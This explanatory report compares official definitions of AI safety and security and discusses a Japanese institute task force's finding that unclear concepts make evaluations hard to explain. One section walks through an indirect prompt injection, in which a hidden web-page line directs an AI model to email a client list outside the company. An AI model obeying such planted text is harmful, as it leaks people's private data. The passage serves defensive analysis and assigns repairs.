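# Competing definitions and frameworks for AI safety, and why they make evaluations hard to explain

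## What problem do companies report, and which concepts does it involve?

AI safety evaluation means checking whether an AI model, or a product that contains one, meets stated safety criteria, through tests or a review of documents and processes. Governments, standards bodies and AI developers have published a lot of guidance on how to do this, and companies choose from it when they plan an evaluation or have to defend one. The guidance differs on what safety covers. Japan's government AI safety institute includes fairness and privacy. Its British counterpart, which changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025, focuses on the most serious risks rather than on bias.

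In April 2026 a task force of companies in Japan reported that companies find it difficult to explain, inside and outside the firm, why they need to evaluate AI for safety and how they should do it. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026), this is because concepts related to AI safety "are not yet unified" and several reference frameworks exist side by side. A reference framework is any law, standard, guideline or company policy that an organisation cites as the basis of its evaluation.

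### The task force and its evidence

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is a small government body that studies evaluation methods and writes guides to them. It had about 30 staff in March 2026, compared with roughly 200 at the British institute, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). In September 2025 it released the AI Safety Evaluation Environment, a free, open-source tool for testing AI that takes in and produces text. The tool puts 258 preset questions to the AI, and a second AI judges whether each answer matches what was expected. A person uses a 92-item checklist to assess matters the questions can't cover, such as accountability and how a company runs the product. The scores fall under ten headings, including harmful output, misinformation, privacy, security and data quality.

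The task force began work a month later to collect feedback on this tool and list possible improvements. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書 (2025年度版)* (2026), the full report in Japanese, lists the members as SB Intuitions, NTT, NTT DATA Group, NTT DOCOMO BUSINESS, Citadel AI, NEC, Nomura Research Institute, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks, Microsoft, Ridge-i and "others". No company led the group, and the Mitsubishi Research Institute acted as secretariat and facilitator.

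Members met monthly from October 2025 to March 2026. Each company presented its AI business, how safety fits into it, and the difficulties it had faced. Members also tried the tool, focusing more on how a business would use it and which functions it lacked than on how easy it was to operate. The task force then interviewed four outside experts, who saw the questions in advance and talked freely: Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University; Hiroaki Sakuma, executive director of the AI Governance Association; Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer who teaches at Kyoto University and runs the firm Smart Governance; and Keiji Tonomura of the law firm Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu.

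The result is a record of opinions. The Japan AI Safety Institute's full report marks many points with a Japanese phrase meaning that somebody held this view, but doesn't count how many members shared it. It also documents no case of a customer, an auditor or an authority rejecting a company's explanation. The members came from eleven technology and consulting companies, with no banks, hospitals or shops among them. J-AISI chose companies with a strong interest in developing the tool, and all of them are active in one country. Some also have a commercial stake. Citadel AI, for example, makes a product for testing and monitoring AI models. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド(第1.20版) 概要* (2026), a summary of J-AISI's evaluation guide, lists that product among the tools consulted for the guide. J-AISI, which published the finding that companies want more guidance, would itself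 write much of any new guidance.

Still, the finding deserves some weight, because J-AISI had asked the task force to comment on a piece of software. Members answered that comprehensive guidance had to come first, and that the tool would be one way to follow it. Since they were asked about software and ended up asking for definitions, they probably do have trouble with definitions. The four experts, who took no part in the members' discussions, all said that companies cannot judge what they should deal with and how far they should go. But this complaint is about how much is enough, and a company could have it even if everyone used the same vocabulary.

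### Two questions and four requests

According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's full report, companies need to be able to explain what they evaluated against and why that scope is enough, both when making internal decisions and when dealing with customers, auditors, business partners or authorities. The institute says there are so many frameworks, and the relations between them are so unclear, that the answers tend to become ad hoc and depend on who gives them.

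For example, a sales manager might tell a customer that the company checked its product under J-AISI's ten headings, while a security engineer answers the auditor from a list of known attacks. Both statements could be true, but they imply different ideas of what the company had to check, and a colleague who inherits the file would have no obvious reason to prefer either. Members described this kind of split. J-AISI's guide includes security within safety, yet many firms treat the two as separate subjects, with separate checklists and separate people in charge. Some members thought this made decisions harder, while others said the separation was easier to understand, so the group did not agree on a remedy even for the first complaint in the list.

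The summary and the full report present the finding slightly differently. The summary describes a difficulty in explaining why evaluation is necessary. The full report mostly covers that difficulty in a separate discussion of budgets, and the members who complained about unclear concepts were talking about basis and scope. The difference matters because a shared vocabulary might well help a company name the framework it used, but it is less clear how it would persuade a finance director to pay for the tests.

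J-AISI had already tried to supply a shared vocabulary. It offers its evaluation guide as a "common language" for explanations inside and outside a company, as the Japan AI Safety Institute put it in March 2026, and the edition that the task force worked with had been out since March 2025. The members knew the guide, since the tool puts it into practice, and they reported the problem anyway. They asked for four clarifications:

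- Terms and objects: where the AI model ends and the AI system begins, and where the system ends and the service to customers begins.
- Types of risk: a classification that separates, for example, legal risk, national security, human rights and damage to reputation, along with the kinds of incident that can occur.
- The purpose of evaluation at each phase: whether a test during development, before release or in operation serves as a quality check, as a gate that the product must pass, as a guide to improvement or as material for an audit.
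- Links to international frameworks: what Japan's guidelines have in common with the main foreign frameworks and standards, and where they differ.

J-AISI expects that with these, companies could show which framework an evaluation is based on and which issues it covers, and would find it easier to decide whether to use AI. Nobody has tested that expectation. A company could partly meet the first and third requests itself by writing down what it tested and why. It could not meet the fourth alone, because its customers and auditors would also have to accept its account of how one government's document relates to another's.

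### The concepts, with a chatbot as the example

In an online shop's customer-service chatbot, which answers questions about deliveries and refunds, the AI model is the trained component, a large language model that generates text in response to text. The AI system is the product in use: the model, the shop documents it searches before answering, the tools it uses to look up orders, and its filters, permissions and monitoring. *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, 2026) adds a wider term, AI service, for the system plus the human work around it, such as staff monitoring the chatbot's answers and communicating with the people it affects. It also distinguishes three roles. A developer trains the model, a provider builds it into a chatbot and offers that as a service, and a business user, here the shop,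 uses the chatbot. One company can hold several roles.

Even if the developer has tested the model thoroughly and found nothing wrong, the chatbot can still promise a refund that the shop abolished last year, because its search turned up an old policy page. It can also reveal another customer's address, because somebody gave it too much access to the order database. Members of the task force said that tests of the model alone miss accidents that start in search results, outside tools, permissions or settings. Such tests can also flag problems that the whole system would prevent, such as an insult that the shop's filter would have stopped. Testing the whole system catches more, but a system has so many parts that the work can become unmanageable, and members wanted guidance on what a reasonable scope would be. Suppliers can also update the model or a cloud service without the shop's involvement,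 so last month's results may no longer apply to the current chatbot.

Even "AI system" has no settled definition. The two ministries behind the Guidelines, MIC and METI for short, use their own, which requires a software element that can learn, and print two others for reference. One of these, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers an engineered system that produces outputs such as content or recommendations for goals that humans set, and does not require learning. A chatbot that follows a fixed script would fall outside the ministries' definition but arguably inside the ISO and IEC one, so the choice of definition could decide whether the shop has anything to evaluate.

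The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) guide defines evaluation as judging whether an AI system is appropriate from the viewpoint of AI safety. This covers only what the system can do to its end users and to the outside environment it reaches, such as databases and third-party services. It excludes effects on other people and on society at large. For a shop's AI system, an evaluation would therefore cover bad refund advice but not job losses in the shop's call centre. A company that follows the guide also adopts this scope, perhaps without noticing, and saying that it followed the guide does not explain why that scope is enough.

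J-AISI also updates the guide. In July 2026, three months after the task force reported, it added checks for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out actions by themselves. Those checks probably apply if the shop lets its chatbot issue refunds as well as explain them. When the shop says what it evaluated against, it has to include the edition of the guide. J-AISI advises companies to repeat evaluations in any case, and to expect the scope to differ between development, provision and use.

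Four kinds of document can serve as the framework, and they differ in how binding they are. A law binds the shop. Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information applies to its customer records, and if it serves customers in the European Union, it also has to consider the EU's AI Act. A standard sets out requirements or methods that experts in a standards body have agreed on. Companies usually adopt standards voluntarily, and for some, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management, an independent body can certify that a company meets the requirements. A guideline is advice. The two Japanese ministries call their own Guidelines "non-binding soft law". A company policy is one that the shop or its suppliers write for themselves, such as a rule that the chatbot passes every refund above a certain sum to a human. Several AI developers publish company policies on severe risks from their most capable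 models.

Laws, guidelines and company policies overlap in practice. The EU has a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models meet their obligations under the AI Act, so a developer may cite the code when the duty comes from the law. "We comply" can therefore mean several things. A company that says it complies with data protection law is reporting that it met a legal requirement, which an authority can check. If it says this about a guideline, it is reporting a choice, and if it says this about its own policy, it is reporting that it followed rules it could have written differently.

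How much detail the answers need depends on who is asking. Inside the company, the product team wants to know what to fix before launch, the risk team wants to know who answers for a leak, and management has to approve both the launch and the cost of the tests. Customers, auditors and authorities outside the company did not choose the tests and cannot easily ask the engineers about them. Suppose the chatbot gives acceptable answers to 250 of the 258 questions in J-AISI's tool. The product team then has eight faults to fix. An auditor will want to know which version of the chatbot was tested and who judged the answers. An authority will ask about its own law, which the questions may not cover. The shop, as the chatbot provider's customer, will ask whether any of the questions concerned refunds. J-AISI did not write them for a particular industry, so the shop may well have to write its own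 questions about refunds.

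## What do official documents and standards mean by “AI safety”?

The shop with the chatbot could take its definition of safety from any of several official texts, and its choice would change what it has to test. Showing one customer another customer's address is clearly a safety problem under some of these texts, but not under the oldest. Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele note in *The terminology of AI regulation* that neither the literature nor regulation defines the term consistently. Much of the disagreement arises because engineers and governments started from different concerns. Engineers who write standards for machines and other products define safety in terms of injury and damage. Governments that took up AI safety around 2023 started from a list of worries about AI and broadened the term to cover them.

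### Safety in product standards

The standards bodies ISO and IEC defined safety years before chatbots built on large language models appeared. The 2014 edition of their Guide 51, which advises committees on how to deal with safety in standards for any kind of product, defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". *Definition and Scope of AI Safety*, a Korean study by Yoo, Noh and Cho, finds the same wording in an ISO and IEC report on trustworthy AI, which also defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A product is therefore safe when people accept the remaining chance of such harm. Guide 51 doesn't set a tolerable level of risk, because that depends on the context and on society's current values, so two companies can use the same definition and still disagree about whether a product is safe.

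Oiwa (2026), in *AIエージェント時代の品質と安全*, describes how engineers put this idea into practice for software that could hurt someone. They list every risk in advance, build in a countermeasure for each, and check at the end that none is missing. "Safe" then means that every listed risk has a working countermeasure. This method suits a robot arm with one job but suits a large language model badly, because the developer doesn't build the model for a particular use and so can't derive the list of risks from one. According to Oiwa, the remaining option is to protect the system from outside, with filters and similar software around the model.

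The US standards agency NIST gives a closely related definition in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023. It calls a system safe if, under defined conditions, it doesn't endanger people's lives or health, property or the environment. NIST took this definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness. Someone must specify the conditions before a claim that a system is safe means anything.

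NIST lists "safe" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and covers security, privacy and fairness under others. A lender whose AI discriminates falls short of the framework, but discrimination alone is not a reason to call the AI unsafe in NIST's terms.

### The Japanese definition and its British citation

J-AISI includes those other characteristics in AI safety. Its evaluation guide, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), defines AI safety as a state in which safety, fairness, privacy protection, security and transparency are all maintained, on the basis of a human-centred approach. This is roughly what ISO and NIST call trustworthiness. The task force's companies knew an earlier edition of the guide.

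That definition uses "safety" on both sides, which looks circular in English but not in Japanese. The umbrella term uses a loanword, セーフティ (*sēfuti*), while the component is the ordinary Japanese word 安全性 (*anzensei*), which the guide uses for avoiding harm to people's lives, bodies, property and minds, and to the environment. The English edition, Japan AISI's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), uses one word for both, so it needs a reminder that "safety" is only one element of "AI Safety". An auditor abroad who skims it could easily mistake that element for all of AI Safety.

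The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the paper that set up the British institute, defines AI safety differently, as an activity rather than a property of an AI system. Its glossary defines the term as "The understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms may be deliberate or accidental, may affect anyone from one person to the whole world, and may be physical, psychological, social, economic or of some other type. The glossary defines AI security separately as protection against attackers, though the institute's remit covered both. The government called these working definitions and acknowledged "debate and disagreement" over several of the terms.

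Both institutes count psychological harm, which Guide 51 leaves out unless it amounts to damage to health. Coleman and colleagues explain why this matters with the example of full-body scanners at airports. The scanners were meant to make flying safer in the technical sense, but they intruded on passengers' privacy and made some people feel less safe. A standard that covers only injury and damage would not count that feeling as harm.

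J-AISI and the British institute do not share a definition of AI safety, although J-AISI cites the British paper beside its own. In the full guide, the citation supports only a note explaining that the social risks in the definition include physical, psychological and economic ones. J-AISI credits the definition itself to the *AI Guidelines for Business* of two Japanese ministries. But in its summary slides of the same guide, J-AISI omits the ministries and gives the British paper's web address as the only source. Anyone who works from the slides would therefore attribute the definition to the British government, which did not write it.

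The credit to the ministries is also only partly right, because J-AISI made the definition itself from their material. The list of terms in MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026), the Japanese original of the Guidelines, has entries for AI systems, AI models, AI agents and AI governance, but none for AI safety. The components come from a passage on principles, which tells businesses that it is important to secure safety and fairness, protect privacy, keep systems secure, and provide information so as to improve transparency and meet their accountability. J-AISI turned these actions into a description of a state. It left out accountability, reasoning that a company secures it by checking the other elements and making clear who is responsible for what.

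The Japanese and British texts differ in ways that a company would have to explain. The British definition mentions deliberate harm. J-AISI's definition mentions outside attacks on the system but not misuse by the user, which appears only in the test items, such as whether a system refuses to give out information useful for terrorism. J-AISI also treats an evaluation as a judgement on whether the system is appropriate, while the UK government wrote that its evaluations are not pass/fail tests and would not designate any system as "safe". A company that cites both should tell its auditor whether its evaluation results judge the system or only describe it.

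### Texts that set a scope

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines 68 terms in Article 3 but does not define AI safety. It uses narrower terms instead. A "safety component" is a part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. "Risk" combines the probability of harm with its severity. "Systemic risk" applies only to the most capable general-purpose models and means large-scale effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A claim to have evaluated safety under the AI Act could therefore refer to a machine's emergency stop or to a language model's effects on society.

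The Act's definition of a serious incident is probably the closest it comes to a list of harms. Yoo and colleagues summarise the definition as covering death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Apart from critical infrastructure and fundamental rights, this is close to the list in the product standards.

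*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only "emerging risks" from general-purpose AI, meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. Over 100 experts contributed to it, with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. The 2025 edition also addressed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The 2026 edition dropped these after a consultation, partly to complement other work such as that of a UN scientific panel. Although the report kept its title, a company that cited the 2025 edition as its reason for testing privacy cannot cite the 2026 edition for the same purpose.

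The report covers scams and fake intimate images because frontier AI makes them easier. It doesn't select risks by severity, so a discriminatory hiring tool could ruin many careers and still fall outside its scope.

### One word for safety and security

In Chinese, 安全 (*ānquán*) means both safety and security, so "safety" in the English title of China's AI Safety Governance Framework is a translator's choice. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the framework's second version in September 2025. The full title of TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a January 2026 draft guideline on applications of AI, contains 安全 twice. The first is part of the usual word for cybersecurity, while the second follows "AI application", where a translator could equally well write "safety" or "security".

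The Chinese word gives no reason to think the committee meant to exclude anything, though an English reader may infer that from either choice. The framework's list of risks includes flaws in models and data, misuse, and effects on employment and ethics, so its 安全 covers roughly what the British glossary divides between AI safety and AI security. The organisations that drafted the January guideline included two large state banks, Huawei, Ant Group and a statistics centre of the health ministry, which suggests that TC260 was not writing only for security engineers. The Chinese wording doesn't settle the separate dispute over whether security is part of safety.

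Japanese developers have the opposite problem, with two English words and no good Japanese term for the pair. Sekine (2025), in *生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト*, presented a project to build shared Japanese tests for generative AI. Sekine gives the project's scope in English, as "Safety & Security", and asks for suggestions for a suitable Japanese word. In Sekine's draft classification, 安全性 is a heading that covers discrimination, information leaks and misuse. The slides also carry J-AISI's name, but J-AISI's guide uses the same word for a narrower component, alongside fairness and privacy.

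Yoo and colleagues, two of whom work at South Korea's AI safety institute, distinguish narrow from broad AI safety. They define narrow AI safety as a technical standard under which developers remove hazards and add safeguards so that the system does no harm, and pay attention to bias, explainability, robustness and transparency. Broad AI safety is a state of sufficient technical and institutional preparation for everything that could go wrong, including misuse and damage after release, with the provider held responsible. A government that adopted the narrow concept would focus on research into more robust systems, while one that adopted the broad concept would focus on accountability rules, independent certification and insurance.

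This is a proposal by researchers, not a legal definition, and the split is not clear-cut. Even the narrow version includes bias, which Guide 51's definition of harm leaves out, so a company that says it has adopted "the narrow definition" would still have to specify which one.

### The definitions compared

| Text | State, property or activity? | Which harms count? | Does deliberate misuse count? | Only severe harm? | Model, system or society? |
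|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | State: freedom from intolerable risk | Health, property, environment | Only if foreseeable | No, but only intolerable risk | Product or system |
| NIST, "safe" | Property | Life, health, property, environment | Not stated | No | System, under defined conditions |
| UK government, 2023 | Activity | Any type | Yes | No | AI in general; harm at any scale |
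| Japan AISI, 2026 | State | Physical, mental and economic harm, unfairness, privacy breaches, security failures | Through test items | No | Mainly the system and its end users |
| Bengio and colleagues | Sets a scope | Emerging risks | Yes | No, but only frontier risks | General-purpose models and systems; society |
| EU AI Act | No definition | Health, safety, property, rights, society | Partly | Only for some terms | Component, system or model |
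| China's framework | One word for the state and its protection | Broad, including social effects | Yes | No | Model, system and society |
| Yoo and colleagues, narrow | Technical standard | Harm from the system's own faults | No | No | System |
| Yoo and colleagues, broad | State of preparedness | Physical, economic and social | Yes | No | System and society |

None of the definitions restricts AI safety to catastrophes. The 2023 glossary counts harm of any size, and the government included bias and discrimination among the first evaluation topics it listed for the British institute. The institute now concentrates on the most serious risks, so a company that reads only the definition will expect a wider set of British tests than the institute's current priorities suggest.

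### Two meanings of risk

Several of these texts define safety in terms of risk, and "risk" has two official meanings. In product safety, it combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. EU legislators adopted this meaning, and MIC and METI describe the size of a risk the same way when they advise businesses to match their precautions to it. In ISO's risk management standards, risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad.

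Oiwa treats the first meaning as an expected value, which can be written as

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

where each p is the probability of one kind of failure and each s is the size of the damage it would do. (The EU definition says only that the two are combined, without prescribing multiplication.) Suppose that a bank's AI handles 100,000 loan applications a year and wrongly refuses one in 1,000, at an average cost to the applicant of $500. That comes to 100 wrong refusals and $50,000 of expected harm. If there is also a 1% chance in any year of a leak that would cost customers $1 million, the total rises by $10,000, to $60,000.

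Under the second meaning, the bank has to start with its objectives. If it wants to halve the time an application takes, the chance of missing that target is a risk, and so is the chance of beating it. Deciding not to use AI also carries risk. If nobody at the bank knows whether the system wrongly refuses one applicant in 100 or one in 10,000, that uncertainty is part of the risk, whereas the first calculation reduces the range to a single average.

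A safety engineer and a finance director can therefore both call a project "low risk" and mean different things. Oiwa thinks ordinary talk about AI risk mixes the two meanings, as people worry both about the harm AI might do and about being unable to identify all of it in advance. The second worry grows with AI agents that can act in many areas of life.

ISO and IEC also mix the meanings. Their report on trustworthy AI uses both, according to a table of definitions compiled by Yoo and colleagues. It defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, as Guide 51 does, but defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Together, these definitions make safety the freedom from intolerable effects of uncertainty on somebody's objectives. Read literally, that would make a missed sales target a safety issue. Surely nobody intended this, but a company that copies both definitions into its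 own policy will also copy the contradiction.

### Four incidents under each definition

Official documents and standards differ on whether it is a failure of AI safety when a bank's AI refuses a loan because of the applicant's nationality, a chatbot shows one customer's record to another, a warehouse robot crushes a worker's hand, or a language model helps a user make a chemical weapon.

| Text | Biased loan refusal | Leaked customer record | Robot injury | Help with a weapon |
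|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | No | No | Yes | Only as foreseeable misuse |
| NIST, "safe" | No; a matter of fairness | No; a matter of privacy or security | Yes | Probably, as danger to life |
| UK government, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan AISI, 2026 | Yes, as fairness | Yes, as privacy | Yes, as safety | Yes, as safety |
| Bengio and colleagues | No | No | Only if general-purpose AI runs the robot | Yes |
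| EU AI Act | High-risk use | Possibly a serious incident | Safety component, if the AI has that function | Systemic risk |
| China's framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yoo and colleagues, narrow | Yes | If a fault or attack caused it | Yes | No |
| Yoo and colleagues, broad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The robot injury comes closest to a case that all the texts count as an AI safety issue, but a company that sells chatbots will never have one. The texts disagree about whether the incidents such a company does have to worry about are AI safety issues.

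Testing for the biased refusal is simple in principle. Japan AISI suggests checking whether a system's answers change with personal attributes that should not affect them. The bank could submit 1,000 applications twice, changing only the nationality, and count how many decisions differ. But the guide is written for systems built on large language models, and many credit-scoring models are not. It also concentrates on direct effects on end users. If a bank clerk operates the system, the applicant is arguably not an end user, so the incident fits Japan AISI's definition but may fall outside its scope for evaluation. The UK government listed biased outputs under "societal impacts", to be studied partly after release with data from real use. ISO and IEC define bias as a systematic difference in treatment, which the bank can measure. They do not define fairness because, as Yoo and colleagues report,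 the standards writers considered the concept too dependent on social and ethical context. The bank would have to decide for itself how many differing decisions are too many.

The right test for the leaked record depends on how it leaked. J-AISI's items include asking the system for personal information it should protect and checking what it reveals from the documents it searches. Those tests would catch a chatbot that discloses too much. If an attacker manipulated the chatbot into opening the customer database, the relevant items come under security, and the company needs simulated attacks and a review of access permissions. The British paper makes the same division, with privacy harms in one area of evaluation and weak safeguards in another. Under Guide 51, the company would need none of these tests for safety, although data protection law would still apply.

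A maker of robot arms who follows Guide 51 would list the ways an arm can hit or trap someone, estimate how likely and how serious each is, add guards and an emergency stop, and test them. Japan AISI first covered this kind of harm in its July 2026 checks for AI agents. Where an agent operates physical equipment, it now describes the goal as control that prevents serious harm to people's bodies and to nearby objects. The British definition is wider than the tests that came with it. It clearly includes accidental physical harm, but none of the four areas of evaluation in the 2023 paper (capabilities useful to malicious people, societal impacts, safeguards, and loss of control) obviously covers a hand crushed by a robot.

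Evaluators measure different things when they test whether an AI would help someone with a weapon. J-AISI's item checks whether the system refuses or keeps dangerous information out of its answers. The British approach measured capability, meaning how much the AI could help a malicious person, as judged with the help of specialists. A model with strong knowledge of chemistry behind a good filter would do well on the first test and badly on the second. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because capability tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons.

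## Is AI security part of AI safety?

AI security means protecting AI systems against attack, theft and tampering. Whether a company counts it as part of AI safety affects which team runs a test, which report includes the result and who has to fix any fault. J-AISI treats security as part of safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates them by intent, assigning unintended harm to safety and deliberate attack to security. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), from the technology company Cisco, defines them separately but recommends that companies manage them together.

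### The case for each answer

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) argues that AI has brought its own risks, such as inputs that trick a system into unauthorised actions, on top of ordinary cybersecurity risks, and that safety and security are closely linked in practice. An evaluation that covers everything in J-AISI's definition, including security, won't leave out a risk because of its label. But a customer who hears "we did an AI safety evaluation" learns very little about what the company tested.

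Lin and colleagues define AI safety as the property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when inputs, goals or conditions are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's resilience "against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". A security problem therefore needs an adversary, something of value and a weakness to exploit. A medical AI is unsafe if it misreads an X-ray because of a flaw in the image, and insecure if an attacker has poisoned its training data.

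Their main argument is that the two kinds of risk need different tools, and they illustrate it with a message from Alice to Bob that could be changed by accident or on purpose. Alice can guard against noise on the line by attaching a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation and notices if the numbers differ. A checksum doesn't protect against Eve, an attacker, because she can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key, which Eve doesn't have.

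The same holds for testing a chatbot. A company can use 100,000 ordinary conversations to estimate how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice. That estimate is of little use against an attacker, who chooses questions deliberately and can repeat the one that works.

The division is less clear when somebody misuses a system without attacking it. If a user asks a chatbot for malicious code and gets it, nobody has tampered with its data, algorithms or operations. Lin and colleagues nevertheless list this kind of intentional misuse under security, and list the avoidance of "inherently harmful instructions" under safety. Their table would therefore classify the same response as both a security failure and a safety failure.

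Chang and colleagues define AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. They define AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values". They argue for managing the two together because attackers combine attacks on both. An attacker might use one manipulated input to get past a content filter and extract confidential training data.

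Cisco's framework has one list of 40 attack techniques, grouped by what the attacker wants, and another of 25 kinds of harmful content, from hate speech to unauthorised medical advice. Chang and colleagues recommend testing combinations, such as whether a given way of bypassing safeguards can make a model produce each kind of content. Pairing every technique with every kind of content would give 1,000 combinations, so a company would have to choose which to test. The two lists remain separate, and the framework's short name, "AI Security Framework", again omits safety.

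Lin and colleagues also want joint management, so their position is closer to Cisco's than the title of their paper suggests. They point out that an attack can cause an accident, such as when someone hijacks a self-driving car, and that training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate or less fair for ordinary users. A security team that counted only blocked attacks would miss this loss of accuracy or fairness.

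### A hidden instruction in a web page

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise a supplier's web page. The assistant is a language model that can read web pages, open the company's files and send email. Somebody has added a line of white text on the page's white background, telling any AI that reads it to email the client list to an outside address. The model receives both the employee's request and the page as text, mistakes the hidden line for an instruction and sends the list. This attack is called an indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants the instruction in material the AI will read instead of typing it into the chat.

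Judged by intent, this is a security incident, and Lin and colleagues use prompt injection as a prime example of one. But they also describe an overly trusting model, the weakness the attacker exploited here, as a "safety vulnerability". In their terms, this is therefore a security attack that succeeded because of a safety flaw.

In a second version of the example, there is no attacker and nobody means any harm. The page openly asks customers to email their account details to the supplier's help desk, and the assistant does so, although the employee asked only for a summary. The assistant has made the same mistake and private data has left the company by the same route, but under the intent criterion this is a safety incident rather than a security one. Whether a leak is "unintended" also depends on whose intention counts. In the first version, the attacker intended the leak, but the developer,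 the employee and the clients did not.

Intent is still useful for designing tests. A tester who expects an attacker will try many wordings and hide them in different places, which a tester looking for honest mistakes would have little reason to do. But intent is a poor basis for dividing faults between teams, because an engineer who finds the outgoing email in a log may not know whether anyone planned it.

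The broader frameworks cover the incident, but under several headings. Cisco's list of attacks puts injection under an objective called goal hijacking and treats data theft as a separate objective. Private data also appears in Cisco's list of harmful content. Of the ten headings used by the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), the incident falls under at least privacy, security and robustness, since J-AISI's robustness heading includes hostile prompts as well as typing errors. These categories don't establish who should act. J-AISI divides the work by stage, not between safety and security teams. The developer evaluates the model during training, and the provider evaluates the system built around it.

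Several people could prevent a repeat, and most of what they could do would help with the honest page too:

| Repair | Who can make it | Would it help with the honest page? |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model not to obey text in pages it reads | Model developer | Probably |
| Ask the employee before an email leaves the company | Product team | Yes, if the employee reads the message |
| Limit the files that the assistant can open | IT department | It would limit the damage |
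| Scan pages for hidden instructions | Security team | No, because nothing is hidden |

Only the last repair clearly belongs to the security team. If that team is responsible for "attacks" and the safety team for "model behaviour", each can reasonably expect the other to run the test. It would be better to assign responsibility for the incident itself. The security team should probably run the test because it knows how attackers hide instructions, but it has to test the complete assistant with its real permissions. The product team could be responsible for the repair, including any request to the model's developer, and a named manager could decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

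A failed test doesn't always show which repair is needed. The Japan AI Safety Institute reports a wish for evaluations that trace a risk to the part of the system that caused it, but its own tool examines only a system's inputs and outputs.

### How companies divide the work

The Japanese task force reported that many firms treat safety and security separately, although the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) combines them in its guide. According to J-AISI, these firms take safety to cover harmful output, false information and fairness, and security to cover resistance to attack, leaks and risks from suppliers.

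The members who found this separation easier to understand said that AI security is close to the cybersecurity that companies already practise, whereas AI safety depends more on human-centred values. The task force also heard that the parts of AI safety closest to cybersecurity are similar across industries, while harmful content and fairness depend heavily on the industry and the use.

A company that sells one chatbot to banks and another to schools could test both with many of the same hidden instructions, but it would have to decide separately what content is harmful for an adult customer and for a ten-year-old. This difference is a good reason to have separate security and safety teams, but someone should still compare their lists.

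### What the institutes' new names mean

Companies that look to governments for the right term will find that several have changed theirs. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work "won't change". But the institute also gained a criminal misuse team, and the announcement ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. That may be true of the staff's work, but the government's 2023 plans for the institute had included bias, so its stated scope did shrink.

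Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the technology department was dealing with bias through other programmes. Kyle also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. Used this way, "security" covers severe accidents, which Lin and colleagues would call safety.

The AI Security Institute's current work fits that wider meaning. It lists research on cyberattacks and safeguards against misuse, but also on alignment (whether systems behave as intended), on controlling systems that don't, and on making society more resilient as AI spreads. It describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, without using the word "safety" or "security".

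Outsiders have read the change in opposite ways. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* presented the institute's remit as narrower. An entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), describes a "broader mandate" that includes both safety and security. By the British government's own account, the institute dropped a subject but did not confine itself to cybersecurity, so neither reading fits very well. The government also still uses the word "safety". The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (September 2026) refers to the field as "AI safety and security".

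In July 2026 the government broke up the technology department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet on the reorganisation, does not say who took over the work on bias in AI. A company that relied on Kyle's letter to find the British authority on bias would look to a department that no longer exists. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), gave the institute a significant role in developing a shared understanding of technical standards, so it may soon matter more to companies.

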